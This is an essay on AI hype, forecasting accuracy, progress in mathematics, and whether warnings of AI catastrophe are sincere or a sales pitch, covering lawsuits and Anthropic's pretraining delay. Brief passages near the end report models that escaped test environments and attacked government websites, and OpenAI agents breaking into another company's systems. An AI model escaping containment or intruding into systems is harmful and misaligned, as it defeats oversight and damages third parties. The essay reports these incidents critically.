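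The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects, such as design and data work, that clients had paid professionals to do. Judges decide whether the AI's result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the index, reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

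That is more than a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, or a doubling about every three months. That rate can't last long, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%. A sceptic who said in late 2025 that AI could not do most freelance work was right, and on this measure still is, since the best model fails on almost three projects in five. But anyone who took the 2.5% to mean that freelancers had nothing to worry about for years made a bad forecast. Two other strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%, so even someone using a leading model in 2026 could have formed a much lower opinion of AI than a user of the best one.

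Progress in mathematics was faster still. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That was more than the total from 1992 to 2025, when at most four were solved in any one year.

Forecasters who looked at newer evidence predicted some of this. In December 2025, AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* said it was only a matter of time, though AI progress might still stall. Shortly afterwards, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* said AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had solved. By July 2026, AI had made "significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics", according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. These forecasts were much easier to make than those of 2022, since AI had already won olympiad gold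 and solved a few minor open problems.

The mathematics also shows how a new test can be fair. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that AI was starting to automate proof, but that there was very little evidence it could ask powerful questions or find new fields. His test is fair because it draws a real distinction without denying what AI has done. A related claim, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, is less well supported. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

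### People who changed their minds

Caplan changed his mind about AI after a single exam. He wrote in 2023 that AI enthusiasts had falsely announced breakthroughs for decades, but that GPT-4 was a real one.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took longer. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gave three main reasons:

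- In 2023 he had asked Amodei why LLMs, which know so many fields, didn't connect ideas from them to make discoveries. In mathematics they now did.
- AI was already speeding up AI research. Anthropic said that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.
- AI companies mostly want methods that work, whether or not anyone has a theory of why. Trying a huge number of ideas should therefore pay off even more in AI research than in mathematics.

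The first reason is the strongest, because Patel had described the missing ability before it appeared. The last is the most doubtful. Software can check a proof easily, but testing a new training method may take an expensive experiment, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

Patel (2026) kept part of his old view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he answered a reader who objected that AI was doing nothing of the kind in the reader's own job. Patel replied that he had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, and that this does make them less productive. He still thought it wrong to expect a model like GPT-6 to automate all office work.

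After the 2025 olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt gave an interview that Epoch AI titled *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. A year later, in *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) wrote that AI was resolving major open questions by itself, that he expected the trend to continue for another year, and that his profession needed a "radical rethinking". His emphasis had clearly changed, though the two positions are compatible, since an AI can be jagged, meaning very good at some things and poor at others, while its best results keep improving.

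Others have seen the same results and still expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance that an explosion of progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

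Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed mainly about a feedback loop in which better AI can make AI research more efficient, which produces better AI. Kokotajlo expects this to speed up progress enormously once AI does all the research, probably in 2027. Erdil doubts that the loop would run for long with a fixed supply of computer chips, and thinks there is too little evidence for it. Proving theorems doesn't settle the disagreement, because people can test a proof without building a data centre.

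Erdil is hardly a sceptic by the standards of 2022. He predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on the large online games shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

The outcome in 2029 won't justify declaring one of them right and the other foolish, though people will probably do so. If Kokotajlo's figure is 50% and no explosion has happened by then, that outcome was 1.6 times as likely on Erdil's view (80% against 50%), so someone who began by trusting them equally should end up about 62% in favour of Erdil. If an explosion has happened, it was 2.5 times as likely on Kokotajlo's view, and the same person should end up about 71% in favour of Kokotajlo. Their predictions for 2027 may provide evidence sooner, since Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year.

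### Evidence or the crowd?

Patel changed his mind when many other people were doing so, but the timing alone doesn't show whether they influenced him. Social influence seems plausible because he had been debating the question for months, and Thomas Larsen helped write his essay. Larsen also co-wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario of rapid progress that Kokotajlo led. But everyone hears about a proof of a famous theorem in the same week, so people who judge it independently will also change their minds at the same time.

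People's reactions to an outcome are easier to judge when we know what they said beforehand. Patel had asked Amodei his question three years earlier, and Caplan had bet money on his exams. Someone who names no test in advance can always find a reason afterwards to change their mind or not.

How widely a person's beliefs change is another clue to whether they are responding to evidence. The proofs of 2026 are good evidence about mathematics, weaker evidence about office work, and almost no evidence about whether AI companies will make a profit. A person who becomes more confident about all three is probably responding to a mood. Patel revised his views more selectively, keeping his doubts about office work.

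A longer record of someone's forecasts allows another test. People who weigh evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next change their minds, because if they could, they should change them now. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and that he was now thinking of around 2030. A year later he had moved back towards 2027, though the two statements may not refer to exactly the same milestone. One would expect somebody following events to move in both directions. Musk's date has moved later, and a critic who keeps postponing the crash also keeps revising in one direction. This test can mislead over a short period, because one big surprise, such as AI's progress in mathematics, will push all honest forecasters the same way.

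Copying other people isn't always a mistake either. Someone with no training in mathematics who began taking AI seriously because Litt did was relying on a person who could judge the proofs, but someone who did so because Patel and Patel's friends had was further from the evidence. Similarly, a person who gave up on AI in August 2025 and came back in February 2026 may have followed the headlines both times, or may have tried GPT-5 on their own work, found it wasn't good enough, and later watched an agent do the job.

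## Does hype do harm, and what should be done about it?

Someone who follows misleading headlines about AI may lose only a few evenings, but investors, governments and research departments that follow them can commit billions of dollars and years of work. Some scholars think the risk is worth taking, because new technologies need money and cooperation before anyone can prove that they work. Others object that hype misleads people and draws effort away from better uses. A more political view is that hype does harm mainly by entrenching the AI industry, and would do so even if every claim about AI were accurate.

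### Money before proof

Van Lente, who studied the membrane engineers, argued in 2012 that hype gives a new technology legitimacy, direction and coordination. Legitimacy lets researchers work on something unproven without constantly having to defend it. Direction means people know which of many possible designs to try first.

Coordination matters a great deal for AI because nobody can build it alone. Suppose a power company gains 50 units by building a plant for a data centre that opens, and loses 30 if the data centre never opens. Building is worthwhile only if the company thinks the chance of opening is above 37.5% (30/80). The data centre's owner faces a similar choice about the power company. If each thinks the other has a 30% chance of building, neither will build, although both would gain if both did. A shared belief that AI is coming can push both above the threshold, even when nobody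 needs the data centre.

Hype also leads backers to expect a lot. If a field disappoints them, they may all withdraw their funding at once, as they did in the AI winters. A useful technology without a famous supporter may also get no funding.

Hirschman argued that even mistaken optimism can be useful when it hides a project's difficulties, an idea he called the "hiding hand". One of his examples was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh, whose planners counted on a huge supply of bamboo. When the bamboo flowered and died, the managers had to find other supplies and ended up with more varied ones. But Hirschman drew the idea from only 11 projects financed by the World Bank.

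In 2016 the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, partly with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 projects such as dams and railways. On average they cost more than planned and delivered less. Unexpected benefits outweighed unexpected costs in fewer than a quarter of them. The management researcher Lavagnon Ika objected that comparing outcomes with forecasts misses much of the creative problem-solving Hirschman had in mind. The findings may also not apply well to AI, since a new technology occasionally returns a hundred times what it cost, which a dam can't do. Still, they are good evidence against the idea that underestimating costs is generally beneficial.

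### What AI researchers think hype does to research

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. About 67% worked in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students, according to AAAI (2025). Only 36% of them, or roughly 170 people, chose to answer the questions about hype. The chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, from a group chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, gives the results:

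- 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matched reality.
- 74% said that hype was driving the direction of research.
- 12% said that theoretical research was suffering, and 4% that fewer students were interested in academic research.

The chapter adds the last three figures and concludes that 90% thought the mismatch was hindering research. But the question was "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", which assumes the harm, so the result is less striking than it sounds. Respondents could also think that hype was steering research without thinking its influence was bad. The 79% is ambiguous too. The chapter takes it to mean that people overrated AI, but a researcher who thought the public underrated AI would have given the same answer. The survey is decent evidence that many researchers felt hype's influence on their field in early 2025, but it is a poor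 measure of how much damage hype did.

In a 2020 study of about 110,000 AI papers, Joel Klinger and colleagues found that the variety of topics had stopped growing, and that papers with authors from companies were less varied and more influential than academic ones. This fits the idea that enthusiasm for one technique, in this case deep learning (the use of large neural networks), crowds out others. But deep learning went on to produce LLMs, so concentrating on it was productive. The danger of narrowing is easier to see in the 1970s, when funders neglected neural networks. Some technique neglected today may be just as valuable, though nobody can say which.

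Hype can also misdirect people who study its effects. *AI Perception vs. Reality* mentions social scientists who looked for new jobs for truck drivers because forecasters had expected self-driving trucks to arrive much sooner than they did. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a similar complaint by Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech. He says academics who care about the harms of technology often study whatever is new and exciting and neglect older technologies that are hurting people now.

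### Harm from claims that are true

In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) set aside whether the claims are accurate and argue that hype is a problem because it helps to entrench AI. By this they mean that money and power concentrate in the industry, AI spreads quickly across the economy, and the public has little say. A hospital might buy a diagnostic system that works as well as the seller promised, but become dependent on one supplier and never consult its patients or nurses.

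Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, make a related argument about wages. When an executive tells investors that AI will soon do a job, the claim also threatens the people who do that job, and they may accept lower pay as a result. Proving that the AI makes mistakes doesn't help these workers much, because the threat can work even if the AI is worse than they are. Employers often accept lower quality at a much lower price, which Blix and Glimmer compare to the way cheap furniture sells very well even though it doesn't survive a move.

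This seems right, and it matters more as AI improves, because critics who rely on AI being useless will lose their argument. Blix and Glimmer rely on this a little themselves when they say that language models can't think or tell truth from falsehood. They also don't measure any effect on wages. Chowdhary and colleagues' idea of entrenchment includes rapid spread, which isn't harmful in itself. Vaccines and mobile phones also spread rapidly, mostly because people wanted them. To decide whether AI's spread is bad, one has to know what it does for the people who use it, which means knowing whether the claims about it are accurate.

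### What belief can bring about

Performativity covers several different effects. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied financial markets, distinguished theories that only influence people from theories that become more accurate because people use them. He also allowed that using a theory can make it less accurate.

The growth of LLMs is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. Investors believed that larger models would be more capable, so they paid for data centres. Developers used them to train larger models, which were better. Those models were more evidence for the belief, but they existed only because people had acted on it.

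Governments also act on expectations. The political scientist Henry Farrell writes in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (2026) that the Biden administration bet American national security on AGI arriving very soon. A policy like that changes what companies and rival countries do, even if the forecast is wrong.

Farrell also gives an example of the limit. Because he believed in alchemy, the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II spent his realm's money on alchemists looking for the philosopher's stone, but his belief did not enable them to turn lead into gold.

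Suppose a project succeeds only if it gets funding and its method works, and enthusiasm raises its chance of funding from 20% to 90%. If the method has a 50% chance of working, the project's chance of success rises from 10% to 45%. If the method can't work, the chance of success stays at zero and enthusiasm only increases the expected waste. Belief can't make an invalid proof valid, but the two factors aren't completely separate, because funding also buys more attempts at finding a method that works.

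A warning can prompt people to prevent the harm it predicts, which can make it look like hype afterward. In the late 1990s programmers repaired a lot of software that would have misread the year 2000. Little went wrong on the day, and many people concluded that the danger had been hype. If AI companies take precautions because of warnings and no disaster follows, it will be just as hard to tell whether the warnings worked or were false alarms.

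### Are warnings of catastrophe also hype?

Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts promoters' claims about a technology but presents the promised benefits as dangers. In its introduction to a podcast with Vinsel, Vice admitted that its own technology journalists were often fond of criti-hype.

Many commentators now say that the warning that AI could kill everyone works as a sales pitch. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that a machine able to destroy humanity also sounds worth a huge share of society's resources. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), in *Fortune*, makes the same point. Others think the aim is to distract people from present harms, or to persuade governments that only a few large companies can be trusted with AI. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that companies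 gain in both ways from a vague public fear of "AI" as a single thing, because the fear hides particular harms and gives the companies more authority over regulation.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) offers a theory of how such claims survive. Ordinary hype fails if what it promises doesn't arrive soon, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so hardly anyone can check it and investors can stay excited for years. According to the theory, talk of extinction helps by making enormous risks look like a moral duty. That last point describes part of the industry's reasoning well, since Anthropic's founders decided to build a technology they considered dangerous partly to influence how others built it. But the theory rests on statements that Belsunces Gonçalves selected, and it assumes that AGI isn't technically feasible.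 Many steps towards AGI can be checked, and forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would reach them.

The charge assumes that warnings attract investors, and some evidence suggests they at least don't repel them. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) called the possibility of an apocalypse "surprisingly bullish" two months before Anthropic sold its shares. But investors may have wanted the shares because of Anthropic's revenue and ignored the warnings. If talk of doom sold AI, we would expect every company to use it, but Meta and the French company Mistral mostly haven't.

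Alexander (2026) gives the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent, and 72% wanted safety research to have more priority. Many company leaders also gave the same warnings before they had companies. Sam Altman, for example, wrote in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

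Alexander calls the stories about corporate plots "clearly false", which goes too far. Academics also gain when people consider their field important, and a sincere warning can still be good publicity. The Batch, a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, says that some AI scientists and developers have direct incentives to create fear. DeepLearning.AI sells online AI courses, so it has a reason to prefer that people aren't afraid of AI. But some people who gave warnings put their own money at risk. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep his shares.

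The case of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, is weaker than that. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, points out that he had worked there for only four months, which limits what he can have seen there, though he had also worked at OpenAI.

A warning from someone with a motive to give it is weaker evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety. Suppose an executive would warn of catastrophe in 90% of cases where the danger was real and, because the publicity is useful, in 60% of cases where it wasn't. The warning should then multiply the odds of real danger by 1.5. If an academic with nothing to sell would warn in 60% and 15% of those cases, respectively, the academic's warning should multiply the odds by four. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone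 Dies*, makes the broader point that people can't find out whether AI is dangerous by debating executives' motives.

The computer scientist Cal Newport criticizes the companies' conduct, leaving the danger itself aside. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames, but that it can't do anything about this while less careful carmakers exist. He says that AI companies should stop at once and try to stop everyone else if they believe their warnings, and that otherwise they are making money from millions of people's anxiety.

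The comparison with Ford is imperfect because Ford could prevent the fires by no longer making the trucks, whereas a single AI company that stopped would leave its rivals' models just as dangerous. A company could therefore believe its own warnings and still keep building models. This reasoning can also be a convenient excuse, and Newport is right that such a company should be trying hard to slow its rivals as well.

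The claim that extinction talk distracts people from present harms is easier to test. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about present problems such as bias and misinformation. The experiments can't show whether extinction talk takes newspaper space or legislators' time away from present harms, and both are more limited than people's capacity to worry.

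### The warnings meet a lawsuit and a delay

On 12 November 2026 a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), it cites comments by Dario Amodei and Elon Musk about AI's potential to destroy civilisation, and describes models that escaped from test environments and attacked government websites. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that Democrats, who had just won back control of Congress, were stressing the need for regulation.

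A court order to stop would cost these companies far more than any publicity is worth. The executives may not have foreseen this when they gave their early warnings, so the suit doesn't prove they were sincere then. But Amodei published another warning 18 days after the suit. That is hard to explain if the warnings are only a sales pitch, although he also wrote that "with the right choices" people could make the risks very small.

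In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

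Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or between one and two hours for each day of waiting. The effect is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continues. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect. They also want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, which gives them a reason to find six weeks inadequate.

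The forecasters rated another step more highly. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. If the company keeps doing this, the forecasters expect it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

The two or three days measure the benefit to safety, but what Anthropic gave up is much better evidence of its sincerity. Releasing a model six weeks late could lose it customers to a rival, but Anthropic was short of computing power, and the delay may have freed some of it for paying customers. A reader replying to StanislavKrym added that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work, which would be a more lasting sacrifice.

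The timing is ambiguous too. The essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that expected the delay to excite investors would probably have announced it before selling them shares. But Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September, when doing so could still have influenced investors.

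Together, these events are evidence that the warnings are more than advertising, but they don't show that the companies are doing enough about dangers they say could kill everyone. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, and a six-week delay is very short by comparison.

### What might help

The AAAI survey asked whether researchers should organise various responses to hype.

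| Proposal | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Teach the public, press and investors about the variety of AI techniques | 87% |
| Check claims about AI and publish the results | 78% |
| Hold public debates and record them | 74% |
| Rate how mature AI is at several tasks each year | 61% |
| Keep a record of predictions and check them regularly | 59% |

The last figure contains an error, since the chapter breaks it down into 40% and 29%, which add up to 69%. The figures reflect the opinions of about 170 people, and a popular remedy may not work.

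**Public education** has the most support but little evidence behind it. Tully and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were generally less open to using it, but nobody has shown that teaching people makes their expectations more accurate. Lessons also go out of date. A 2023 course that taught students to expect made-up facts and bad arithmetic would have prepared them badly for the models of 2026. Letting people try the product may work better, as Brattström and Hamadi's study of collective learning on X suggests, though it helps little with forecasts.

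**Independent testing** has the best record, since METR's first trial revealed a mistake that programmers had not noticed. But results go out of date quickly, and testers depend on companies for access. Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. This would help if the evaluators could also publish what they found.

**Recorded forecasts** make it harder for promoters and critics to change a prediction's date or definitions unnoticed. In forecasting tournaments run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, about an hour of training made people's forecasts roughly 10% more accurate. But those people had volunteered to be scored. An executive or a columnist can keep predictions vague, and no study shows that a public record would stop them.

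**Disclosure of interests** can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more than when they didn't, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure still gives journalists and researchers something to investigate, and it would probably have helped readers of MIT NANDA's 95% claim.

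Chowdhary and colleagues recommend **political contestation** instead of education. They want opponents to undermine the legitimacy of people who hype AI and to build movements strong enough to choose a different path. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, similarly advises campaigners to start from people's own experience of AI and connect that experience to the power of large technology companies.

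Pressure seems able to change what companies do. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal. The company may have had other reasons to pause, since its agents had broken into another company's systems in July.

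People who contest AI can also gain from exaggerating, since a frightening claim may recruit more supporters than a careful one. Salvaggio (2025), in *Future Fatigue*, warns opponents against rejecting AI altogether, because that leaves it to people who want to use it to gain power. He would rather the public helped design and regulate it. To do that, people need accurate information as well as influence. A town council deciding whether to allow a data centre should know how many jobs it will bring and how much electricity it will use, but it can't learn from those figures whether residents want it.
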